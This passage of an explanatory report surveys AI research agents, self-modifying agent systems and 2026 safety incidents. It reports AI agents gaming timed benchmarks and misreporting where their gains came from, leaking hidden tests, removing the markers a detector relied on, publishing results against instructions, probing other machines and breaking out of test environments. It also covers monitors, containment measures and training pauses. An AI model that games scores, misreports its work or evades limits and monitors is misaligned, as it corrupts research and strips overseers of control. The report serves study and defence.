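Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. When they started from an older record of 2.59 seconds, they cut the measured time by about 23 percent. Most of the reduction came from shortening a training schedule that the testers had deliberately made too long so that the starting code would reliably reach 94 percent.

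Fable 5's best measured time was 22.0 percent below its starting point, but after the testers removed the tricks and ran its solution 200 times, the real improvement was 7.6 percent, to 1.83 seconds. The improvement came from training on smaller versions of the images first and full-size images later. This technique is common in other speed contests but had not appeared in the public CIFAR solutions. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered the idea but never tried it.

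The tricks account for most of the difference between 22.0 and 7.6 percent. Fable 5 prepared the training images before the timer started. It submitted the same program repeatedly in the hope of getting a faster machine, which is another way of selecting a lucky run. It also added a 60-second pause before the timed part to let the GPU cool down, which saved about nine milliseconds.

In several runs, Fable 5 declared its work complete with much of its budget left, then turned to these tricks just after the scaffold prompted it to keep working. Automatic prompts to continue can therefore lead an agent to game the score when it has run out of legitimate ways to improve it.

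Its reports were also unreliable about where the gains came from. One report credited the system with parts of the network that were already in its starting code, and with progress from a 12-second baseline that appears nowhere else in its log.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make an evaluation impossible to interpret. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length given by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The result depends almost entirely on how the cheating counts:

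| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting these attempts as failures probably underrates the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks legitimately, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of comparable models.

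METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more about a later model that appeared to cheat much less, because that model might only have learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

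### Why two studies disagree about cheating

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports no significant reward hacking in its shadow evaluations, while Epoch found reward hacking in both Sol and Fable 5.

The choice of models can't explain much of this. Sol took part in both studies and openly reported a negative result in its shadow evaluation. Opus 4.8 behaved well in the two main shadow evaluations, but in the CIFAR test it also tried to manipulate what the timer measured.

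A more likely explanation is that agents in InnovationEval and the CIFAR speedrun are trying to raise a score. Repeating a training run helps when the best result counts, but it does little to convince a referee who thinks the experiment was badly chosen. The agents in the shadow evaluations could also submit a paper with a negative result, whereas an agent that has to beat a baseline fails if it doesn't beat it.

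The definitions differ too. The shadow evaluation team meant an agent that tries to win a high score with a false claim. Owen also includes reruns that the agent did not properly disclose. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" for a training problem in which a model settles on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The shadow evaluation team might have found more cases under a broader definition. David Africa's review of one paper, quoted in R&D World, called its results "clearly a result of post hoc choices". Choosing an analysis after seeing the results is also a form of selection, even when there is no score to raise.

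However, the presence of a score doesn't explain why agents invent results. The ResearchArena agents often fabricated results while working on open questions, and so did many of the agents that Carnegie Mellon tested on problems from the national laboratories. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent caught results that its subagents had invented because it had instructions to check their work, so the set-up may explain part of the good record.

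Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but not reliably. In a one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, OpenAI's older o3 model cheated in all ten runs of a RE-Bench task. Clearer rules did not help, but adding one sentence that threatened disqualification for any attempt at cheating reduced this to three runs in ten. A difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. In MLR-Bench, however, Claude Code still fabricated results after being told not to.

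On this evidence, the score seems to best explain the reruns and timing tricks, and the instructions seem to best explain some of the rest. Both studies are very small. One examined three shadow evaluations in detail, and the other used one InnovationEval task. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly by giving the same agents the same question with and without a score.

### A checking procedure

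The first step below comes before the run, and a checker can stop as soon as the result fails a later step. Reading the code comes before retraining because rerunning faulty code would repeat the fault. The costs are rough and assume a small project in which one training run takes two hours on one GPU at $3 an hour. They also assume that a researcher's time costs $150 an hour, the rate in the study of ten alignment failures.

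1. Before the agent starts, write down the measure, the baseline, the number of seeds and the training time for each method, and put the held-out data where the agent can't read it. This takes about an hour, or $150, and leaves less data for training.
2. Compare every number in the report with the output files, and look up every reference. A program can do most of this if the scaffold saves all outputs, as the alphaXiv ledger did. Half an hour for the mismatches costs $75.
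3. Count the training runs in the log, including abandoned and nearly identical ones, and compare the claimed gain with what selection alone would produce. This takes another half hour, or $75.
4. Read every change to the code, looking for bugs, leakage, gamed measures and parts of the plan that are missing. Four hours cost $600. An AI reviewer with access to the files can make a first pass, but preferably one from a different model family.
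5. Train the baseline and the new method again with five fresh seeds each, with equal time and tuning, and score the new models once on the held-out data. Ten runs cost $60. The held-out data then can't serve again for choosing between versions.
6. Remove the supposedly important part of the method and train five more times, for $30. If the score stays the same, the gain came from something else.
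7. Look for the method in the literature and in the agent's log, where it may have named its source. This needs someone who knows the field, and three hours cost $450.
8. Test both methods in two other settings, such as another dataset and another model. With five seeds each, that is 20 runs, or $120 if the models are no larger. Lyu and colleagues build this requirement into MLS-Bench.

Software can do more of the work of checking files and code, but it can't certify a result. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a tool that turns a paper's claims into tests and reruns the code. In one published paper, the tool found that the released code doesn't use the temperature setting the paper states. It had no rule for deciding whether the difference mattered and recorded the result as inconclusive. *From Prose to Properties* also warns that a claim can pass every test and still be wrong.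 The checker in *Beyond the Text* has the same limitation, since it compares a paper with its code but doesn't judge whether the experiment was suitable.

On these assumptions, all eight steps cost $1,560, of which $1,350 is the researcher's time. By comparison, the average ResearchArena paper cost $9 to produce. For larger models, computing becomes the main expense. A training run that takes 14 hours on eight GPUs costs $336, so the 35 runs in steps 5, 6 and 8 would cost $11,760.

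## Letting a system modify itself

When an ordinary research agent accepts a false gain, the damage is usually limited to one bad report. A self-modifying agent keeps the change that seemed to produce the gain, and that change affects all its later work, including its later changes to itself. How far an error can spread depends on which parts of the system the agent may edit.

| What the agent changes | Example | What usually stays fixed |
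|---|---|---|
| Instructions and memory | A note of lessons from failed tasks | Base model, scaffold code, evaluator |
| Scaffold code | A new editing tool or search policy | Base model, evaluator, outer loop |
| The improvement procedure | The way the system decides what to change next | Base model, evaluator |
| Model weights | Slightly different values in one layer | Scaffold, evaluator, outer loop |

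The base model is the language model as its developer released it. The outer loop is the program that starts each round and chooses which version to change and whether to keep the result. Meta's playbooks belong in the first row. Nearly all the evidence comes from scored tasks, because most of these systems need a program that can compare two versions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps. Nobody can prove this for a realistic agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. Their first agent was deliberately simple. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then went through 80 rounds, each of which produced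 one new agent:

1. Archive. The system stores every working agent it has produced so far.
2. Choice of parent. The outer loop picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
3. Self-edit. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature. It then receives the proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
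4. Test. The new agent tries ten tasks. If it does well, it goes on to more.
5. Retention. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The system discards the rest.

Unlike a greedy search, the choice of parent can favor a weaker agent. Suppose, as an invented example with a simplified formula, that an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50 percent and has four children gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.1, while one that scores 30 percent and has no children gets 0.3. The weaker agent is therefore three times as likely to be the next parent.

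On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in public Python projects, the success rate rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step for reviewing their own work. OpenAI's o3-mini did the Polyglot exercises, while a different model wrote the new scaffold, so the scaffold did not depend on the model that wrote it.

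Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of the system with parts removed. In one, the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents. The other had no archive, so each agent built on the most recent one. The full system beat both. The first comparison matters more for self-improvement because it tests their assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at changing itself, since that is a programming task.

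In one reported case, an agent gamed its measure. The system was trying to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and a detector looked for such claims using markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and the detector found nothing. The detector relied on output that the agent could edit, which is the same mistake as leaving the scoring code where an agent can edit it.

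### Making the improvement procedure editable

An agent that gets better at programming may plausibly get better at improving itself, since it does so by rewriting its own code. But there is no particular reason to expect the same from improvement at other tasks, such as reviewing papers.

*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that does not need this link. A single editable program contains both a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the next version of the program. Since the meta agent can also rewrite itself, a round can improve how the system makes changes. For example, the system might start recording which earlier changes helped, which would be useful for any task. The archive works as before.

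In *Hyperagents*, the system's coding score rose from 0.084 to 0.267. On paper review it reached 0.710, compared with 0.630 for a baseline that does not change itself. It also improved at reward design (writing the formula that scores a simulated robot during training). These scores alone can't show that the editable procedure was responsible, because edits to the task agent could have produced them. The paper's more relevant finding is that changes to the procedure itself carried over to other subjects and later runs.

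### AIDE² and its seven improvements

Programming tests and paper reviews measure research ability only indirectly. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead graded agents on machine-learning research tasks. Their system, AIDE², comes from Weco, the company behind AIDE, and has two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed sum of money for each task and improves a piece of code, guided by a score it can see. It then submits one solution, which a program scores on private data. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores across tasks. In the outer loop, another research agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions of the inner agent and rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces the old version only if its grade is higher. Because every version has the same budget, no version can raise its grade by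 spending more.

The inner agent started as a simplified AIDE and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, used Claude Opus 4.7 to rewrite it. In eight days the production agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the production agent scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

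The starting agent's search policy was greedy, but the final agent divides its attempts among five styles of solution, from cautious to aggressive, and every five steps it tries another style on its best solution so far. It also reads a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history. This makes the typical prompt about seven times shorter on MLE-bench and about 50 times shorter on FML-bench, so the same money can pay for more steps.

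The grade of 0.778 is probably too high because, like the best of 20 identical runs, each accepted version had the highest of many noisy grades. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection, and the final agent matched or beat the production agent on all of them. The clearest gain was in weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. Both improved versions they tested found the same family of changes to the forecasting code on all three seeds, while the production agent found a comparable solution at most once. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

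Reward hacking also became less common. The team had agents speed up small GPU programs, then checked whether the programs were still faster inside a real training run. Reward hacking fell from 55 percent of the 38 cases (21) to 32 percent (12), a drop that is unlikely to be luck. The production agent's rate was 39 percent, which is only three more cases.

One of the agent's changes altered the evaluation itself. The private scoring program for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault rather than exploiting it. However, an agent that can repair its evaluator could also weaken it, and part of the rise in the grade may come from the patch. This is another reason the outside benchmarks are better evidence.

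Another change added a rule meant to stop the final agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but when the team replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed the choice. The team finds the final agent hard to interpret and can't say which of its parts matter.

### Rewriting a scaffold after one example

AIDE² ran every version on a whole set of tasks before accepting it. Kirgis and colleagues used a looser process when they had Claude Fable 5 improve OpenClaw, the scaffold in their shadow evaluations. The work was an open research question, so no program could grade the new scaffold. Fable 5 rewrote it based on single examples, with little success.

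A single run is poor evidence that a change works, because agents vary so much from run to run. If a problem appears in half of all runs regardless of the scaffold, a useless change has a 50 percent chance of seeming to work on the next run. An agent that keeps every apparent success will fill its scaffold with rules that don't help, and some may do harm.

### Choosing changes by reading the code

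Testing every version on many tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried to avoid it by having the model judge changes from the code alone. (Schmidhuber is one of the coauthors.) Their system, ELITE, repeats five steps:

1. The model looks for weaknesses in the agent's code and writes seven proposals.
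2. It carries out each proposal separately, always starting from the same parent.
3. Ordinary scripts discard versions that don't compile or have lost a necessary function.
4. The model compares the remaining versions, looking for parts that complement, duplicate or contradict each other. It then writes one new agent that combines the compatible parts.
5. Stricter scripts check that the new agent starts and can use its tools. If it fails, the old agent stays.

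In ELITE, no agent attempts a benchmark task until the process is over. The team compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that judges an agent by how well its descendants do. All three started from the same agent and used DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two older systems chose their agents by scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The comparison also included two other benchmarks, which were new to all three systems.

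| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts while evolving | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE is less than two tasks behind the leader on SWE-bench Pro, where the older systems had an advantage because they had selected their agents on the same tasks. The older systems gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with the Darwin Gödel Machine paper's finding that the system's improvements carry over to other benchmarks. The starting agent may explain part of the difference, since it already scored 64 percent and had less room to improve than the original one, which scored 20 percent.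 The result also varied with the model. With Qwen 3.7 Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained six points on SWE-bench Verified but nothing on Polyglot.

ELITE depends heavily on the scripts in steps 3 and 5. Without them, the success rate on SWE-bench Pro ended at 59.4 percent, slightly below where it started. In one run that the team examined, six of the first seven versions scored between 77 and 83 percent, but the seventh scored 3.3 percent. The scripts can detect an agent that does not start, but not one that starts and performs worse. In this run, two of the five accepted agents performed worse than their predecessors.

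Reading code was also not clearly better than testing. Ren and colleagues had the system run all seven versions on 30 tasks and keep the best. With this method, the system reached 91.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ELITE on the two new benchmarks. This comparison is based on a single run.

### A model that edits its own weights

The systems described so far do not change the model itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit itself without any training. During a session, the model can read and change its weights with Python code, run itself up to 20 times on practice problems, and compare its answers with and without an edit. The software blocks all ordinary training methods.

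The model's main weakness was that many of its answers to mathematics problems never ended. It often repeated one sentence until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens (word fragments). In one session, it compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on to the next, for answers that finished and answers that did not. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction u, scaled to length 1. It then changed a weight matrix W in layer 8 to

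W′ = W − α · u · uᵀW, with α = 0.05.

For any input x, the component of the output along u is uᵀWx. After the edit, it is uᵀW′x = (1 − α) · uᵀWx, because uᵀu = 1. The edit therefore reduces the output along u by 5 percent and leaves the output in all perpendicular directions unchanged. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

As a safeguard in later sessions, the software tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best of the three raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8 percent, by increasing a single setting by the same amount in all layers of one type. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens, so much of the gain seems to come from finishing answers rather than from better mathematics. A user who allowed longer answers might see a smaller gain.

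Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy never fell over the sessions, which is true of the version in use. But three unrelated edits would come out in rising order of accuracy one time in six by chance.

The team also overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model then had to find and repair the fault. Its repair raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the original. The repair also restored most of the copy's ability to answer questions about images, although the model had tested only on text. Subtler damage would be harder to find, because this noise was 200 times as strong as the normal variation between weights, and the largest damaged value was almost 1,400 times the typical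 one.

Smaller models of the same family could do neither task. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise to themselves, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. A strict test before acceptance would have caught that edit.

### The cost of checking each change

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, asked whether self-improvement is worth the tokens it uses. They gave agents a sequence of programming and command-line tasks and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. The "tax" is the number of tokens used to improve the agent rather than to do the tasks, including those used on changes that the agent later rejects.

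They compared four published methods with an agent that never changes and with a very simple method of their own. After every four tasks, the simple method has the model revise a single note of at most 2,048 tokens based on recent failures. It doesn't test the note. The figures combine results from two models and two sets of tasks, with 388 scored attempts for each method.

| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy | Tokens, in billions | Share of the tax spent on testing |
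|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | 54.5% | 0.93 | – |
| Simple note | One note | 59.2% | 0.95 | 0% |
| ReasoningBank | Memories of past tasks | 53.6% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | Scaffold code | 57.1% | 2.55 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | Reusable skills | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | Scaffold code | 54.9% | 2.73 | 93.6% |

The three methods that test their changes used roughly three times as many tokens as the simple note and were no more accurate. Most of the extra tokens went to rerunning old and new versions on tasks the agent had already done. On one set of tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had, compared with 182 million on the tasks themselves. More than half of Meta-Harness's extra tokens went to versions that no later task used.

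The cost difference is much more certain than the ranking by accuracy. With one run per setting, the agent with the simple note solved 225 tasks, the agent with Meta-Harness 217 and the unchanged agent 207. The task sequences were also short. In the programming tasks, the agents lost everything they had learned once they had done 15 tasks, so an expensive change had little time to make up for its cost.

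A change that uses many tokens can be worthwhile if it reduces the tokens needed for later tasks. With one of the models, Meta-Harness used 30 million fewer tokens than the simple note on 89 command-line tasks, or about 0.34 million fewer per task. Its tax was 578 million tokens, which would have taken about 1,700 tasks to recover if it had then stopped changing and the saving had continued.

Zhang, Li and Wang did not test AIDE², ELITE or the Gödel machines, but testing also accounts for most of the resources that some of these systems use. The ELITE team estimates that the Darwin Gödel Machine used 2.9 billion tokens and ELITE used 80 million.

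### Four tests of self-improvement

A higher score after self-modification can have several causes, and four tests help to tell them apart:

- Inheritance. The change has to remain in place for later work. An agent that thinks longer about one question has not improved itself.
- Unseen tasks. The gain has to hold on tasks that played no part in choosing the change.
- Equal computation. The system has to beat one that spends the same amount of computation without modifying itself, for example on repeated attempts at each task.
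- A better next round. The changed system has to be better at finding further improvements than the system it replaces.

Only the last test distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary optimisation of a program that happens to be an agent.

| System | Inherited? | Holds on unseen tasks? | Beats equal computation without self-modification? | Improves the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
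| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Disputed | Partly: it beat a version in which the original agent made all the changes | Some evidence, from the same comparison |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Ahead of a fixed system on paper review | Unclear, since the fixed system needed no search | Some evidence: changes to the procedure helped elsewhere |
| AIDE² | Yes | Yes, on four benchmarks | Not tested: budgets per task were equal, but leave out the eight-day search | Inconclusive |
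| ELITE | Yes | Yes, on two benchmarks | Not tested, though it cost less than two rivals | Not tested |
| Self-Rewriting (Fan and colleagues) | Yes, in the edited weights | Yes, on 490 problems | Not tested | No: each session started from the original weights |
| Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI | Yes, for the changes they adopted | Slight gains over no change | Doubtful: a simple note did as well for a third of the tokens | Not tested |

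Most systems pass the first two tests, but hardly any have faced a proper version of the third. For AIDE², such a test could add the full cost of the eight-day search to the starting agent's budget for the final tasks. The search would look better as the number of tasks grew, because its cost is paid only once, while the extra budget is needed for every task.

AIDE²'s developers ran a separate experiment for the fourth test. Weco's production agent had done all the rewriting in the eight-day run, so the improved agents had never improved anything themselves. The developers put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the production agent in charge of three others. Both groups started from the same inner agent and ended with almost identical average grades, 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent reached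 that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs per group are too few to tell whether that was luck. The team calls the result inconclusive and says it would cost too much to do enough runs for a firm answer.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has somewhat better evidence, because its improved agents produced better successors than the original agent could. But the original agent had only two basic tools, and giving it a decent editor may help with every later change without speeding up the process any further. In the ELITE run that the team examined, the first accepted change added 21.7 points and the next four together added 5.0. The benchmark's ceiling may explain some of this slowdown, since an agent that solves 82 percent of the tasks can gain at most 18 more points. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, similarly concludes that in limited settings systems have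 improved how they produce later changes, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

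## Limiting and responding to unsafe actions

A research agent runs code, spends money and often holds passwords for other services, so it can do harm even when its results are correct. Here, an action counts as unsafe if it goes beyond what the people in charge allowed and puts their money, their data or someone else's computers at risk. Reward hacking mainly spoils the result, though a single action can be both unsafe and reward hacking.

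### Five kinds of unsafe action

An agent can exceed its limits on time or money. In 2024, when The AI Scientist's experiments reached their time limit, the system tried to raise the limit in its own code instead of making the experiments faster.

An agent can also expose a credential. One of the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* committed an access token, which works like a password, to its repository. Deleting the file doesn't remove the token from Git's history, so the owner has to cancel the token.

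Cases of agents deleting work are harder to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a near miss with an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. When its commands stopped responding, the model issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine and lost any unsaved results. The command timed out before it took effect.

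The same model also accessed systems outside its task. After it found that a resource was missing, it began to explore other running machines. It entered some that belonged to the person it was working for, and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines.

The best-documented case of publishing without permission is from the NanoGPT speedrun, which OpenAI used as an internal evaluation of this model. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and got past the restrictions on outside access to do so. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions.

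OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but contestants had already seen its new learning rate schedule. Six later record entries cite it, including the human record at the time and the Claude Code entry that beat that record. So some of the contest's progress, by both people and another company's agent, came from an unauthorised upload.

### Ordinary precautions

Instructions are a weak safeguard because agents forget them or, as in the speedrun, follow a conflicting one. The precautions below don't depend on the agent following instructions.

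| Precaution | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated machine | Damage to other people's files and jobs | Damage to the agent's own work |
| No internet, or only a few permitted sites | Contact with outside systems, unauthorised publishing | Misuse of the permitted sites |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Wide or lasting damage from a leaked token | Harm within what the token allows |
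| A spending cap | Runaway bills | Waste below the cap |
| An evaluator the agent cannot write to | Changes to the score or the rules | Reward hacking through code the agent may edit |
| Approval before costly runs | Large mistaken jobs | Many small ones |
| Complete logs that the agent cannot change | Unsafe actions that leave no trace | Problems in logs that nobody reads |
| A tested way to stop everything | Jobs that continue after the agent has stopped | Harm done before the stop |

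A limit works only if the agent can't edit it. The agents in the shadow evaluations had credit with the model's provider, and they couldn't raise that balance by changing a file on their own machines.

Restricting internet access hinders research more than the other precautions do. Agents can make progress on a scored task offline, as they did in the speedrun, but an agent with an open research question needs to read the literature. One compromise is to have an agent with web access but no credentials collect the papers, and another agent run the experiments offline.

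Short-lived credentials help most when nobody is monitoring the agent. Suppose an agent leaks a token at nine on Friday evening and the owner notices at nine on Monday morning. If the token expires after an hour, a thief has at most one hour to use it instead of 60. If the token only permits reading one dataset, the thief can't delete anything.

The stop procedure is often the least tested safeguard. Ending the agent's session doesn't necessarily end its subagents or the training jobs it has started on rented machines. A simple test is to start a harmless job of each kind, give the stop command, and check that every job has ended and the charges have stopped.

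### Measuring whether the rules hold

Most benchmarks record only an agent's score. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) also measured whether the agent kept to its permitted files and whether every attempt was recorded. All the evidence comes from scored tasks.

In Wong's scaffold, a language model proposes one change per trial and a worker program applies it and runs the training. Separate code, called the control plane, has authority over everything else:

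1. It checks that the change touches only permitted files. If not, it rejects the trial before any training starts.
2. It writes a marker file and lets the training run. If the program crashes, the marker remains, and the next session can't start a trial until the crash is on record.
3. It reads the score and keeps the change only if the score beats the best so far.
4. It adds one record to a ledger, whatever the outcome, and deletes the marker.

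The invalid-action rate is the share of trials that crash or that a check rejects. Provenance completeness is the share of trials whose record has identifiers for the proposal, the code change, the run, the score and the decision.

Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks, from simple classification to a version of autoresearch. Of these, 236 improved the score, 662 ran properly without improving it, and 547 (38 percent) were invalid. Of the invalid trials, 242 crashed, 220 were proposals that could not be carried out, and 85 had invalid settings.

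Every trial had complete provenance, but Wong stresses that the design guarantees this, because no trial can begin until the previous one has a record. The result confirms that the code works as intended, but not that the files behind each record are intact, since the program computes all five identifiers from the trial number.

There is much less evidence on forbidden edits. None of the 547 invalid trials involved one, and the agent had little opportunity to make one because most of the tasks let it change only a list of settings. Wong tested the check by forcing a single trial to edit a protected file, and the control plane rejected it. These results don't show how well the check would work against a persistent agent like OpenAI's.

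For comparison, Wong ran 50 trials with a loop that logged only valid runs. It left no record of 43 trials, including all 30 on one task, where every trial failed. These losses also follow from the design, and 43 in 50 is not a typical figure, because Wong chose the two tasks for their different failure rates. The practical danger is that a loop that drops failures would also leave no record of any forbidden edit that a check had rejected.

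The ledger also revealed a mistake in the study. Each record includes a fingerprint of the editable files, and the fingerprints showed that 15 series of trials had not all started from the same code. Wong reran all 15, and the scripts for the rerun deleted the faulty ledgers. Other programs on the same machine can therefore delete a ledger even if the agent can only add to it, which is a reason to keep a copy elsewhere. Wong did not test whether people find more errors when they have such a ledger.

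### Research agents and agents under test

Most of the agents in the serious incidents of 2026 were taking tests of their hacking skills, and few were doing machine-learning research. The table draws on the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and on other reports.

| Agents | What they were doing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed 20 July | Research, as an internal evaluation | Published a result without permission |
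| OpenAI's agents, July | Hacking test | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's Claude, disclosed 30 July | Hacking tests | Broke into three organisations |
| Meta's Muse, disclosed 5 August | Hacking test | Broke into another company |
| Google's Gemini, May, disclosed 18 September | Hacking test | Broke into three companies |
| OpenAI's agents, summer, disclosed 25 September | Gathering information from US government sites | Went beyond their instructions |
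| An OpenAI research model, September | Training | Gained limited internet access |

In the Hugging Face case, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to work in isolation. The agents on government sites did less damage. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some of them found access keys at the Department of Education but collected only public information. Others reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

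These cases come from tests of hacking skills, which encourage break-ins in a way that research tasks don't, so they are weak evidence of how often a research agent would break into anything. They are stronger evidence that containment can fail. Several developers wrongly believed their agents could not reach outside systems, and research agents run on the same kinds of models and machines.

### The first pauses

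OpenAI stopped internal use of its long-running model after incidents such as the speedrun upload. In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and worked around an automatic check that had blocked it. Each action can look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which addresses the instruction drift seen in the shadow evaluations.

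OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier situations. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no detection rate. OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity, but they included the command to end every process and the attempts to enter other employees' machines, which a stricter judge might have rated higher. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before disclosing the episode on 20 July, and reported no serious circumvention since restoring it.

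That same day, OpenAI shut down the service that runs code during training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restored the service with many more restrictions. It also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) for its latest models intended for release.

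Most of the changes were ordinary precautions on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network limits, fewer permanent privileges and better security logs. In its 18 August update, OpenAI said many workloads involving Astra, its most capable model, were still on hold and that safety research would move to the secured machines first. The largest planned run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

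OpenAI also requires a process to stop after an alert unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If the process keeps running during that time, an agent that acts every ten seconds can take another 180 actions. The monitor for the long-running model prevents this by pausing first, but then every false alarm interrupts someone's work.

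The restrictions moved research to other models more than they reduced it. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the week after new limits on Astra took effect on 7 August. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had accounted for about a quarter of the total allocation, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. A pause that covers one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

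Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet from testing environments, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause covered higher-risk training environments.

### What has resumed since October

OpenAI's second pause was broader and covered training for its most capable models. The company announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents on government sites. It later gave a different cause, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause would therefore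 have begun on 20 September, five days before the announcement.

Training resumed without internet access, but first OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that an agent could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

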